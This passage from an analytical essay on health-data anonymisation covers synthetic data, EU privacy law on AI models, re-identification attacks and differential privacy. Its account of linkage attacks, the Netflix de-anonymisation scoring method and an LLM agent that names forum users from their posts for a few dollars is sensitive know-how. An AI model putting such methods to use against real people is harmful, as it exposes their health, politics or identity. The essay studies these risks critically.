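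The same platform also holds real records with direct identifiers removed, dates shifted and record numbers scrambled. To use these, researchers need the board's approval, a request form and a consultation, and staff charge $150 an hour for their work, according to WashU's *Levels of MDClone Data Accessibility and Pricing*. To use the synthetic version, a researcher gets access to the platform, builds a query and downloads the result. InformationWeek's *How Synthetic Data Accelerates Coronavirus Research* reported that this took an hour of training and a signed data use agreement, while approval to use real patient data took weeks or months. The time saved mattered in 2020, when researchers were looking for treatments for a new virus.

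The report's four questions have these answers for WashU:

1. **Who held the veto, and on what ground?** The university's ethics board, because research on identifiable records puts patients at risk.
2. **Did the safeguard meet that ground?** The university thinks so, on the basis that no record belongs to a real patient.
3. **Did the research go ahead because of the safeguard?** It went ahead sooner. The board might well have approved many of the same studies on real records after a few weeks or months.
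4. **Who could still object to what remained?** The university, which controls access to the platform and can enforce its data use agreement.

The waiver therefore seems unlikely to do net harm at WashU. Foraker described uses such as predicting sepsis and sorting heart failure patients by risk, and the board would not have weighed long-range effects anyway.

The same method is more worrying when a commercial buyer uses it. According to *Synthetic Data*, from the research institute at CHEO, a children's hospital in Ottawa, synthetic data match no real individuals but preserve the "statistical patterns and relationships" of the originals, and companies as well as researchers can use them. If the invented hospital had sold a good synthetic copy of its records, the copy would have shown the same illness rates in each neighbourhood. Improving the synthetic data makes them more useful to both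 cancer researchers and insurers.

Critics also doubt that patients no longer have a stake in synthetic data made from their records. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* points out that these patients may never have agreed to this use of their records, or to commercial use of the output, and argues that they should know how others may use even non-identifiable versions of their data. *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* warns that privacy laws deal poorly with the risk that a synthetic file reveals information about a real patient. Better software might fix such a leak, but it would not resolve the objection about consent.

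Canada draws the line elsewhere. According to Dawson College's *Research Activities Exempt from REB Review*, the national ethics policy exempts research on *anonymous* information, which never had names attached, but not research on *anonymised* information, which had names that were later removed. A Canadian board therefore still reviews a study that uses hospital records with the names removed, although the researcher need not get consent. Synthetic records fit awkwardly into this scheme because they never had names attached, but software makes them from records that did.

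Some researchers do seek review. For *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, the ethics committee of Ghent University Hospital approved the plan for creating and using synthetic discharge letters before the researchers sent them to an outside cloud service. *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction* went ahead without board approval, partly using notes written by a general language model, which contained no real patient data. That waiver is easier to defend because no hospital had to hand over patient records to produce those notes.

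### AI models trained on personal data

An AI model is also a statistical product of its training data, so a developer may argue that the model itself is anonymous. Ireland's privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, when a model counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered in December 2024 in Opinion 28/2024.

It refused to assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Regulators must assess each model individually, considering the means that anyone could reasonably be expected to use. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or that a user obtains such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The developer has to show this with documents, such as records of how it selected the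 data and how the model withstood attempted attacks.

The Opinion then considers a developer that broke the law while training a model. If the model still contains personal data and another company deploys it, that company should check how the developer trained it. A regulator may take the unlawful training into account when it assesses the deployment. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone deploys it, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the earlier illegality should not affect that operation. The GDPR would still cover any personal data that customers later type into the model.

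A company might copy thousands of posts from a patients' forum without a legal basis, train a model on them, and then show that nobody can extract the posts. The patients could then no longer use the GDPR to object to the model, even if their complaint was that a company was profiting from their illnesses. A regulator could still act against the training, and the possible penalties listed in the Opinion include fines and, in serious cases, orders to delete the data or the model. The EU's AI Act also applies to models whether or not they contain personal data, so other authorities would have some power over what the model does, but not over the patients' original complaint.

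### Whose ability to identify people counts

A hospital that replaces names with codes and keeps the key can still identify its patients, but a buyer without access to the key may not be able to. The EU's Court of Justice considered this difference in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, for comments on whether they were due compensation. It sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key linking codes to names. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who regulates the EU's own institutions, agreed with them. A lower court annulled his decision because he had not examined whether Deloitte could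 identify anyone.

The Court of Justice overturned that judgment and sent the case back. It accepted that coded data are not always personal data for everyone, because coding may prevent a recipient from identifying people. But it held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when the organisation collects the data, and depends on whether the organisation itself can identify those people. The SRB should therefore have told people that Deloitte would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

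Nobody had vetoed the transfer in advance, so the case does not fit the pattern of a safeguard overriding a refusal. A recipient that can't identify anyone may not be bound by the GDPR's limits on what it does with the data. The case still preserves a modest check, because people who hear about the recipient beforehand can protest or decide not to answer.

Two months after the ruling, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, but it is separate from the package's amendments to the AI Act. Those amendments reached provisional agreement in May 2026 and are now in force. At the time of the agreement, the privacy half of the package was still "considerably more contested", according to *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Legance.

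Under the Commission's wording, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person. Under a draft recital in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a collection of governments' comments, passing the information to someone who could identify the person would make it personal data only for that recipient. A data company could thus hold coded hospital records and sell them to an insurer able to match them to customers, and only the insurer would have duties to the patients under the GDPR.

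The EDPB and EDPS (2026) jointly urged lawmakers to reject the change, saying it went beyond the court's rulings and would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), Truth on the Market complained instead that regulators had already stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything". Among governments, Austria was glad to keep the existing definition, while Sweden favoured clarifying it.

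The Council of the EU, which represents the governments, deleted the new definition from its drafts. In a June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), its presidency conceded that the Commission's approach would relieve companies of various obligations. But it warned that whether data counted as personal would then depend on each company's capabilities and internal arrangements, which would make the law harder to enforce. The presidency preferred a new article on pseudonymisation that repeats the court's point about recipients and asks the EDPB for an opinion on how to apply it.

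The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the position keeps the definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. Rudl (2026), however, writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the definition stays the same only on the surface, because the new rules on pseudonymisation are meant to make AI training easier. The Council would also let companies with a "legitimate interest" train AI on personal data without pseudonymising it, although people could still object. According to White, the Council's text also mentions a need to maintain appropriate safeguards, so the check would be looser but would not disappear.

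Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament had no position of its own by 25 October. Rudl expects one in February 2027. In its *Ranking* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments from members, including some from the centre-right European People's Party that would limit the scope of privacy protections. Parliament must settle its position before negotiations between the two institutions can start. Until they agree on a change, the GDPR's existing definition applies as the court interpreted it in the SRB case.

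## Re-identification, and harm that needs no names

Once a hospital's records legally count as anonymous, the patients have little to rely on except the anonymisation. Somebody may still work out whose record is whose. Even if nobody does, people can be harmed, like the households in the invented city that paid more for life insurance.

### Matching records with names

The standard way to re-identify people, or link supposedly anonymous records back to named people, is a *linkage attack*. The attacker compares the anonymous file with another file that has names in it. Suppose an American hospital deletes its patients' names and publishes these four records, with each patient's ZIP code (the American postcode):

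| Record | ZIP code | Date of birth | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00011 | 3 May 1961 | F | depression |
| 2 | 00011 | 19 September 1974 | M | asthma |
| 3 | 00012 | 3 May 1961 | F | diabetes |
| 4 | 00012 | 8 January 1950 | M | kidney disease |

The attacker also has a list of local voters:

| Name | ZIP code | Date of birth | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Keller | 00011 | 3 May 1961 | F |
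| Paul Marsh | 00012 | 8 January 1950 | M |
| Simon Marsh | 00012 | 8 January 1950 | M |

Ruth Keller is the only voter who matches record 1, so she probably has depression. Record 4 matches the Marsh twins, and the attacker can't tell which of them has kidney disease. Records 2 and 3 match nobody, perhaps because those patients don't vote. Even the match with Keller could be wrong if another woman born on the same day lives in her ZIP code and never registered. The attack works well only if few people in the whole population share the same details.

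The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney made such attacks famous in 1997, when she found the medical information of the Massachusetts politician William Weld. According to *How unique am I?*, a page from her own project AboutMyInfo, she needed only the ZIP code, birth date and sex that appeared on a voter list.

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated that ZIP code, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of the US population. With county in place of ZIP code, the figure fell to 18%. She based the estimates on 1990 census counts of how many people in each age group lived in each area. The voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which she had bought for $20, shows why three details can be enough. It held 54,805 people, while five ZIP codes, two sexes and a hundred years of birthdays allow 365,000 combinations, so most of those voters probably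 had a combination that no other voter shared.

Golle repeated the exercise with the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63% instead of 87%. Both figures estimate the share of people an attacker could single out. To name them, the attacker also needs a list that includes them.

In a later experiment, Sweeney's team tried to put names to the public health and genetic profiles of 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project. About 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that the team named 241 people, or 42% of those who gave all three details and 21% of the 1,130. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames.

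### Films and forum posts

Removing birth dates and ZIP codes stops this attack, but other facts can identify people too. In October 2006 the film rental company Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films, and published 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for contestants to use. Its privacy policy allowed it to disclose ratings "on an anonymous basis", so it didn't need to ask the subscribers. Netflix assured subscribers that even someone who knew all their ratings probably couldn't reliably find them in the data.

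Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. They imagined an attacker who knows a few films that a colleague has watched, roughly what she thought of them and roughly when she rated them. Their program gives every record in the file a score for how well it fits these facts. Unusual films count for more, because the weight of each film is

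1 / log(number of subscribers who rated it)

A film with 100 ratings therefore counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The program then compares the two best scores and reports no match if the gap between them is too small. This check matters because Netflix had published the records of only about one subscriber in eight, so the person being sought might not be in the data.

They tested this on the Netflix file. Eight ratings were enough to pick out 99% of the records, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were up to 14 days out. With dates accurate to within three days, two ratings were enough for 68%.

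So few facts are enough because each one rules out a share of the wrong records that remain. If each fact rules out half, a file of N records still contains about N × (1/2)^m wrong ones after m facts, so 19 facts reduce 480,189 records to fewer than one. A file twice as large requires only one more fact. In practice an obscure film rules out far more than half, and 90% of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the 500 most popular.

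The two researchers also tried the attack on a few dozen real users of the Internet Movie Database, where people review films publicly and often under their own names. They looked for these users in the Netflix file and found two very strong matches. One person's private ratings revealed his political views, and the researchers thought they could also guess at his religion. Nobody confirmed the matches, and the researchers warned that such a small sample can't show how many people an attacker could find this way.

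Language models have extended the attack to ordinary writing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn career profiles, which made their real names easy to check. A model summarised each user's posts, removing names, links and usernames but keeping details such as employers and interests. An AI agent then searched the web for the person. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

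These users weren't hiding, so the result overstates the danger to people who are. A harder test used the AI company Anthropic's interviews with 125 scientists, which the company had published after removing some details to protect them. Another researcher, Li, had already tried to identify the scientists in 24 of the transcripts and succeeded with six. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 transcripts and believe they got nine right (7% of all the scientists interviewed) and two wrong, though they had to judge the matches themselves.

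They also built a system to match accounts in bulk. When they set it so that 99% of its matches were correct, it linked 45.1% of the Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the Netflix method. Most of the gain came from having a model reason about the most likely candidates. Without that step, the system linked only 4.4%. It found just 2.8% of the matches when it had to connect the same person's comments in different film forums on Reddit. How easily people could be identified from their writing varied widely, at least with the models of early 2026.

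Lermen and colleagues think a skilled investigator would notice the same clues the models do, but would need hours for each person. Under the EU's GDPR, whether data count as anonymous depends partly on the cost of identifying people. A file of interviews that was anonymous when only a determined investigator could identify anyone may become personal data when identification costs a few dollars. Whoever holds the file would then again have legal duties to the people in it.

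### Ohm's argument and the reply to it

In 2010 the American law professor Paul Ohm argued in *Broken Promises of Privacy* that lawmakers had relied too heavily on anonymisation. He thought attacks like those on Weld and Netflix had undermined the legal distinction between personal and anonymous records, because somebody with the right outside knowledge can nearly always identify a person in data detailed enough to be useful. Listing each newly discovered identifier would not solve the problem, since outside information keeps growing. He wanted lawmakers to weigh the benefits of sharing particular data against the harm, considering who would receive the data, how much they would get and what motive anyone had to identify people.

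The usual reply is that the famous attacks succeeded against poor anonymisation. The Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, argued this when Sweeney's genome study came out. Its *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* calls her work important but denies that it is an indictment of de-identification.

For files like the one in the table, the reply is convincing. Safe Harbor would reduce each birth date to a year and each ZIP code to an area of more than 20,000 people. In an area of 20,000, sex and year of birth divide everyone under 90 into about 180 groups of around 110 people each. An attacker with a voter list would have more than a hundred candidates for a typical record.

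The argument is less convincing for long records. Safe Harbor leaves diagnoses and treatments in the file, and a history of unusual treatments can identify a patient much as a list of obscure films can identify a viewer. Somebody who knows about a colleague's broken wrist, rare infection and hip operation may be able to find that colleague's record. A hospital could remove the rarer details, which would make the file less useful, or give it only to buyers who promise not to identify patients, which would make it harder to get. This trade-off is close to what Ohm described.

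The disagreement makes little difference to the households in the invented city, because their premiums rise whether or not an attacker can identify patients. Ohm's proposal would have helped them more than better anonymisation, because it would have required somebody to consider the buyer's purpose.

Regulators have mostly responded to such attacks by asking for better anonymisation. In 2000 the US health department issued the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which lists exact birth dates and small geographic areas among the details to remove when anonymising health records. Sweeney had used both in her attack three years earlier. The European Data Protection Board wants AI developers to show how well their models withstand attempts to extract personal data. An organisation that meets either standard still avoids most of the duties that apply to personal data.

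Some have tried to extend review instead. Drabiak-Syed (2010), in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, notes that a national bioethics commission recommended in 1999 that ethics boards oversee research on coded samples, in which a number replaces the donor's name. Congress had not acted on this by 2010, and a 2015 proposal by federal agencies also failed.

In 2008, after statisticians showed that they could tell whether a particular person's DNA was part of a pooled set, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, withdrew such pooled genetic data from its public website. It said it might offer the data to researchers who applied for access. The NIH was responding to the risk of identification, but an application also gives somebody a chance to ask what the research is for.

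### The Havasupai blood samples

About 650 members of the Havasupai tribe live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 one of them asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University who had worked with the tribe since 1963, for help with diabetes, which affected nearly half of the tribe's adults. Martin approached the geneticist Therese Markow, who agreed to look for a genetic cause but also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her the tribe probably wouldn't be interested. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), she almost immediately applied for a grant to study schizophrenia.

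The court had to view the facts in the light most favourable to the tribe. Most of those facts come from an investigation by Stephen Hart, a lawyer whom the tribe and the university chose together. Drabiak-Syed also relies on his report.

From 1990 onwards, more than 200 tribe members gave blood. Martin had told the tribal council that the research was only about diabetes. The consent form was broader, and more than a hundred people signed a statement that the research would "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". In 1991 a new researcher, Daniel Benyshek, noticed that people were reluctant to sign papers and began asking for spoken consent instead. He told them, and believed, that the study was about diabetes. Markow later maintained that Benyshek had collected written forms and that they had gone missing when she moved to another university.

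The researchers soon concluded that genes did not explain the tribe's diabetes, but scientists at Arizona State and elsewhere continued to use the blood. Researchers used it in 23 papers and dissertations, 15 of them about schizophrenia, inbreeding or the migration of ancient peoples. Members of the tribe felt the work on schizophrenia and inbreeding stigmatised them. The migration studies traced their ancestors to Asia, whereas the Havasupai believe they originated in the Grand Canyon.

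The tribe found out in March 2003, when Martin invited Carletta Tilousi, a member who was studying at the university, to hear a doctoral student defend a dissertation that used the blood. She asked whether he had the tribe's permission. He didn't have it, and said he had thought Markow had taken care of it. In May the tribe banished the university's staff from its reservation.

The tribe sued for $50 million in 2004, and Tilousi and 51 other members brought a separate case. A federal court dismissed several of the members' claims, including lack of informed consent. It held that they had known they were having blood drawn, so their consent was valid even if somebody had misled them about the reason. It also rejected their privacy claims because they had given the blood voluntarily. A state court then threw out both cases because the plaintiffs had not explained how they arrived at the sums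 they wanted. The Arizona Court of Appeals reversed that decision in November 2008.

The parties settled in 2010 before any court had decided whether the researchers had done anything wrong. *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010) reports that the university paid $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe. The university also agreed to return the samples, end its approval of research on them and tell the tribe who else had received them. By then 32 of the donors had died, and the tribe wanted their blood back for burial. Markow denied wrongdoing, saying that she had been "doing good science" and that the consent form covered other disorders.

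The Common Rule applied when the researchers took the blood, so they needed consent and approval from the university's ethics board. The board first approved a project involving the tribe in January 1991, after a summer of blood draws, and that project was about schizophrenia. So the board's review didn't protect the tribe from the research that later upset it.

The rules for the later studies are less clear, partly because accounts of the samples conflict. Hart reported that some samples left the university with information that identified the donors. Markow and the scientists who received them said the samples carried no names, although some had the prefix "HAV". Under current guidance, the Common Rule would not have covered scientists who received coded samples without the key. It probably did cover the doctoral student, because Markow let him consult the books that linked codes to donors.

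Thorough de-identification would have kept the student from tracing blood samples to particular families and put his study outside the ethics board's authority, but it would not have changed what scientists published about the tribe. The harm from those publications is *group harm*, which people suffer through what data show about a group they belong to, whether or not anyone identifies an individual. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* warns that such harm can arise when a collection of samples keeps the group's name.

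Deleting the tribe's name as well might have prevented the stigma, but a study of where the Havasupai came from has to mention them. Relabeling the samples also would not have satisfied people who believed that the blood of the dead should be buried.

The four questions give a mixed result:

1. **Who held the veto, and on what ground?** Every member could refuse to give blood for any reason, and the tribe could keep researchers off its land. The ethics board could also have refused, but it approved the study of schizophrenia.
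2. **Did the safeguard meet that ground?** No. Codes hid names at best, and the members objected to the subjects of the research.
3. **Did the later research go ahead because of the safeguard?** Mostly not. It went ahead because the scientists already had the blood and read the consent form broadly.
4. **Who could still object to what remained?** The tribe could banish the researchers and sue, but only after it had found out by chance.

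The case is therefore good evidence of group harm, but it does little to show that safeguards backfire. Nobody had asked the members about the later research, so the codes did not lead them to drop an objection to it.

Drabiak-Syed describes a survey of 139 consent forms for genetic research. About 9% stated that if a donor withdrew, the researchers would remove the identifying details from the sample and keep using it. People have the right to withdraw from a study for any reason, including that they dislike its purpose, but removing identifying details addresses only the fear of being identified.

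The Common Rule, as revised in 2017, leaves in force any tribal law that gives research participants extra protection, according to NIH slides about the case. Tribes now have a clearer way to refuse new uses of their members' samples. A tribe could require its own consent for each new use and refuse on religious grounds. Such a law may be hard to enforce against a distant laboratory that already has the blood.

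### Reaching people without their names

The Havasupai could at least see that the published studies were about them. Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that an organisation can also act on individuals without knowing who they are, and call such people "reachable". Suppose an insurer's website gives every visitor's browser a number. The insurer sees that one browser has visited several pages about kidney disease and shows it a higher price. The woman using it pays more although nobody at the insurer could name her, so hiding her name does not protect her from this harm.

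The law covers part of this problem. Under the GDPR, an online identifier can make a person identifiable, and HIPAA's list of identifiers includes device numbers. But the insurer can affect householders just as easily by charging more in their neighbourhood, which requires no identifier for any of them.

Governments can reach people in the same way. In 2002 and 2003 the US Census Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security figures on where Arab Americans lived (El-Badry and Swanson, 2007). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained documents about this in 2004. EPIC's *Freedom of Information Documents on the Census* lists a table of larger towns with at least 1,000 residents of Arab ancestry and another organised by ZIP code. The ZIP code table was more than a thousand pages long and counted Egyptians, Iraqis, Palestinians and others separately, according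 to a notice on Politech, a mailing list about technology and politics.

The Bureau had broken no law. Its director, Louis Kincannon, said the tables revealed nothing about individuals and that the same data were already on the Bureau's website, according to American City & County's *Census Bureau Adopts Policy On Sensitive Data Release*. The Bureau's deputy director admitted that it worried about how others would use its information, but said it had "not been given the authority to determine which organization gets which information", in a statement quoted in Privacy International's *US census data on Arab-Americans given to Department of Homeland Security*. An official who objected to the department's purpose would have had no power to act on that objection.

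It is unclear whether the tables harmed anyone. In April 2004 a census analyst emailed the department to ask how it was using a file the analyst had sent in December, because superiors at the Bureau wanted to know. El-Badry and Swanson stress the damage to public trust, which the Bureau relies on for people to be willing to answer its questions.

Later in 2004 the Bureau adopted a review rule. Until then, senior staff had reviewed special tables only for paying customers, which excluded most government agencies because they got theirs free. Under the new rule, employees must try to find out who is asking. If the request comes from a law enforcement or intelligence agency, or concerns a sensitive population, a senior official has to approve it. *Census Issues “Interim” Policy Change*, from the Arab American civil rights group ADC, says an associate director would review such requests. EPIC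 reports that Customs and Border Protection, part of the department, also changed its policy on asking for sensitive census information.

This rule gives the Bureau a reason to review a request even when the answer could not identify anyone. But the rule is weak, because the Bureau described it as interim and could change it without going to Congress, and because it governs only the help that census staff give. Anyone in the department who had the time could still compile similar figures from the public website.

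## What differential privacy promises and what it leaves out

Even two counts can expose one person, though tables of counts, like the ones the Census Bureau gave Homeland Security, look safer than files of individual records. Suppose a hospital will tell anyone how many of its patients have depression, and how many patients other than Ruth Keller have it. If the answers are 812 and 811, Keller has depression.

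The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork explains in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that the hospital can't simply refuse to answer such pairs of questions, because checking every question against all the earlier ones takes too much computation and a refusal can itself reveal the answer. In 2006, Dwork and three colleagues proposed a different defence, called differential privacy. The hospital adds random noise to every answer, and a mathematical rule determines how much.

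### The definition

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius set the more ambitious goal that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can meet this goal in general. Suppose Terry Gross's height is secret, but somebody knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database of average heights then reveals Gross's height to that person, even if she isn't in it.

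Deleting Gross's record can't prevent this, because the database doesn't contain one. Differential privacy therefore has the achievable goal of making the published results almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record is included.

Let K be a method that turns a dataset into a published result, using some random noise. K is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

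Pr[K(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) is in S]

Pr is the probability over the random noise, e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number that the hospital chooses. D and D′ can swap places, so the limit applies in both directions. Including one person's record can make a result at most about 11% more likely at epsilon 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely at epsilon 1.

An attacker might know everyone's record except Keller's and think there is an even chance that she has depression. After seeing a result published at epsilon 1, he can be at most 73% sure either way, and at epsilon 0.1 at most 52%. Buying a voter list or another hospital's file won't get him past these limits, which is why *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) says that the method neutralises linkage attacks.

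Mathematics can't determine the right epsilon. Dwork calls the choice "a social question" and mentions values from 0.01 to about 1.1.

### Noise and the privacy budget

One patient can change a count by at most 1, so the noise has to hide a difference of 1. The hospital can draw the noise from a *Laplace distribution*, in which the probability density of noise of size z is

(ε / 2) × e^(−ε|z|)

The probability of a given amount of noise is highest at zero and falls by a factor of e^ε with each step of 1 away from zero. Suppose the hospital publishes a count of 402. The noise was 2 if the true count was 400, or 3 if Keller's record was missing and the true count was 399. Noise of 2 is e^ε times as likely as noise of 3, the largest ratio the definition allows. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is √2 / ε, or about 1.4 people at epsilon 1.

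Privacy losses add up, so two results at epsilon 1 together have an epsilon of 2. If an attacker could ask the same question a hundred times at epsilon 1, with fresh noise each time, he could average the answers. The typical error would fall from 1.4 people to 0.14, and he would know the true count. To prevent this, the hospital sets a total epsilon, called a *privacy budget*, and divides it among the questions. If it splits a budget of 1 over a hundred questions, each answer has a typical error of 141 people, and even the average of all hundred is typically off by 14. Once the budget runs out, the hospital has to stop answering.

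Counts of groups that don't overlap use less of the privacy budget. If the hospital counts the ill people in each of a city's 150 neighbourhoods, each patient affects only one count, so the whole table uses no more of the budget than a single count. A data company can therefore map illness across the city as accurately as it can measure one neighbourhood.

### Noise on each person's device

In this *central* version, the hospital holds the true records and adds noise only to what it publishes. In the *local* version, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so nobody else holds the true answers.

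A survey can do this with coins. Each resident of a district is asked whether they are ill and privately flips a coin before answering. On tails they tell the truth, and on heads they flip again and let the second coin decide. An ill person says yes with probability 3/4 and a healthy person with probability 1/4. Either answer is therefore at most three times as likely from one kind of person as from the other, so epsilon is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

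If 400 of 2,000 residents are ill, about 300 of the ill residents and 400 of the healthy ones will say yes, for a total of about 700. If nobody were ill, about 500 would say yes, and each ill person raises the expected total by 0.5. The surveyor can therefore estimate the number of ill residents as (700 − 500) / 0.5 = 400, without knowing whether any one person told the truth.

The estimate is less accurate than a central count because it contains noise from all 2,000 residents. For this district, the typical errors are:

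| Epsilon | Most that one record can multiply a result's probability by | Error with central noise | Error with noise on each device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 141 people | 4,472 people |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 14 people | 447 people |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.4 people | 43 people |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.14 people | 0.3 people |

*Centering Policy and Practice* (Cummings and Sarathy, 2024) describes a newer version of differential privacy that shuffles people's reports before the collector sees them. It can be as accurate as the central version while requiring about as little trust as the local one.

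### The district with the most illness

Suppose the invented hospital had used differential privacy instead of selling records without names. In the neighbourhood with the most illness, 400 of the 2,000 residents are seriously ill, and the hospital publishes the count with central noise at epsilon 1. The typical error is 1.4 people, which shifts the rate by 0.07 percentage points. There is a 95% chance that the count is within three people of the truth, so that the published rate falls between 19.85% and 20.15%. That is accurate enough for an insurer to raise prices for the whole neighbourhood.

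Differential privacy guaranteed that each person's own record would make little difference, and here it made almost none. Suppose that the insurer charges more wherever the published count is above 300. The district would avoid the increase only if the noise were −100 or lower, which has a probability of less than one in 10^43. If Keller is one of the 400 and withdraws her record, noise of −99 would be enough, but that is practically impossible too. Her premium goes up whether or not she withdraws it, and so does that of a neighbour who has never been to the hospital.

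If all 400 ill residents withdrew their records together, the published count would be close to zero and the insurer would have no reason to charge more. But the guarantee weakens for groups, because the limit rises from e^ε for one person to e^(cε) for c people. For 400 people at epsilon 1, the limit is e^400, which offers no protection at all. Dwork and Naor expected the limits to "disintegrate with increasing group size", since the point of a statistical database is to reveal facts about large groups. To limit the combined effect of all 400 to a factor of e, the hospital would have to set epsilon at 1/400. The typical error would then be 566 people, more than the number who are ill, and neither an insurer nor a city deciding where to open a clinic could use the count.

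More ordinary caution wouldn't stop the insurer. If the hospital spread its privacy budget of 1 over ten annual counts, each count would have a typical error of 14 people, or 0.7 percentage points. Noise added on each device at epsilon 0.1 would hide this district's rate, but the typical error for an area of 100,000 people would be only 3.2 percentage points.

Dwork acknowledged this limit, writing that what people learn from statistical databases can "cause damage to an individual, even if this individual is not in the database". Her tutorial, *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011), gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer, whether or not she took part. She also benefits, because the finding leads her to join a programme to quit. The district's residents have fewer options, since a household can't do much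 about its neighbours' illnesses.

The same tutorial says that differential privacy at its best can make confidential data widely available "without resorting to" secure data rooms, ethics boards or data use agreements. Dwork and Roth repeated the sentence three years later but left out ethics boards. Noise can replace these controls only as protection against leaks. A data use agreement could have banned using the data to price insurance. No choice of epsilon can prevent that use without also spoiling the figures for everyone else.

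### Whether this is a privacy harm

Many of the method's defenders say that learning about a population doesn't violate anyone's privacy. In 2021 Kenny and colleagues tested the Census Bureau's plan to use differential privacy. They predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and where they lived, and the predictions were as accurate with the protected data as with the Bureau's 2010 data. They took this as a sign that the protection might be incomplete.

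Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that the method had worked as it should. The predictions relied on how names, places and ethnicity are correlated in the population, much as a doctor who learns that a man smokes can infer that he has a higher risk of cancer. "It is not a privacy compromise, it is science," they wrote. If such inferences compromised privacy, most medical research would too.

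In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), 11 of 13 experts on a panel similarly agreed that measures of this kind of disclosure should cover only people in the dataset, and that protecting others "requires a broader ethical framework". Some legal scholars use the term "privacy" more broadly. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) treats intrusive inferences about groups as privacy harms even when the data come from a theoretical model rather than real people.

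There is a good technical reason for the narrower definition, because Dwork and Naor proved that the wider promise is impossible for any useful database. But the narrower definition makes the choice of reviewer more important. If a company's only reviewer is a privacy officer, and higher premiums across a district are not a privacy matter, nobody at the company is responsible for considering them.

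### Rogaway's objections and Mironov's reply

In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway (2015) argued that differential privacy favoured institutions from the start. He thought its users cast the database owner as the good guy and the people who query the database as the adversary. Judging from the history of data breaches, he thought the main threat was the owner, along with thieves and secret government programmes that get hold of the whole database. He also objected that the method counts harm only to individuals, although privacy violations harm whole communities. He added that the method's users presume that collecting the data serves some public good, so they rarely mention collecting less data or none.

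Rogaway wanted to compare the harm that differential privacy prevents with the harm it adds by giving corporations "another means of whitewash" and by convincing policymakers that "crypto-magic" protects people from misuse of their data. This is the right comparison for any narrow safeguard, but he didn't estimate either harm.

He put his criticisms to Ilya Mironov, an expert on differential privacy, who answered that the roles in the mathematics need not match those in a business. A careful company could let its own analysts reach sensitive data only through a differentially private system, in effect treating them as adversaries. The definition also covers the local version, in which people keep their data to themselves and don't have to trust an owner with it.

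Rogaway accepted that this made sense but did not think it changed much. A real system has to store the data somewhere, and he expected the design to be centralised almost every time because of efficiency, familiarity, economics and the authorities' desire to hold data.

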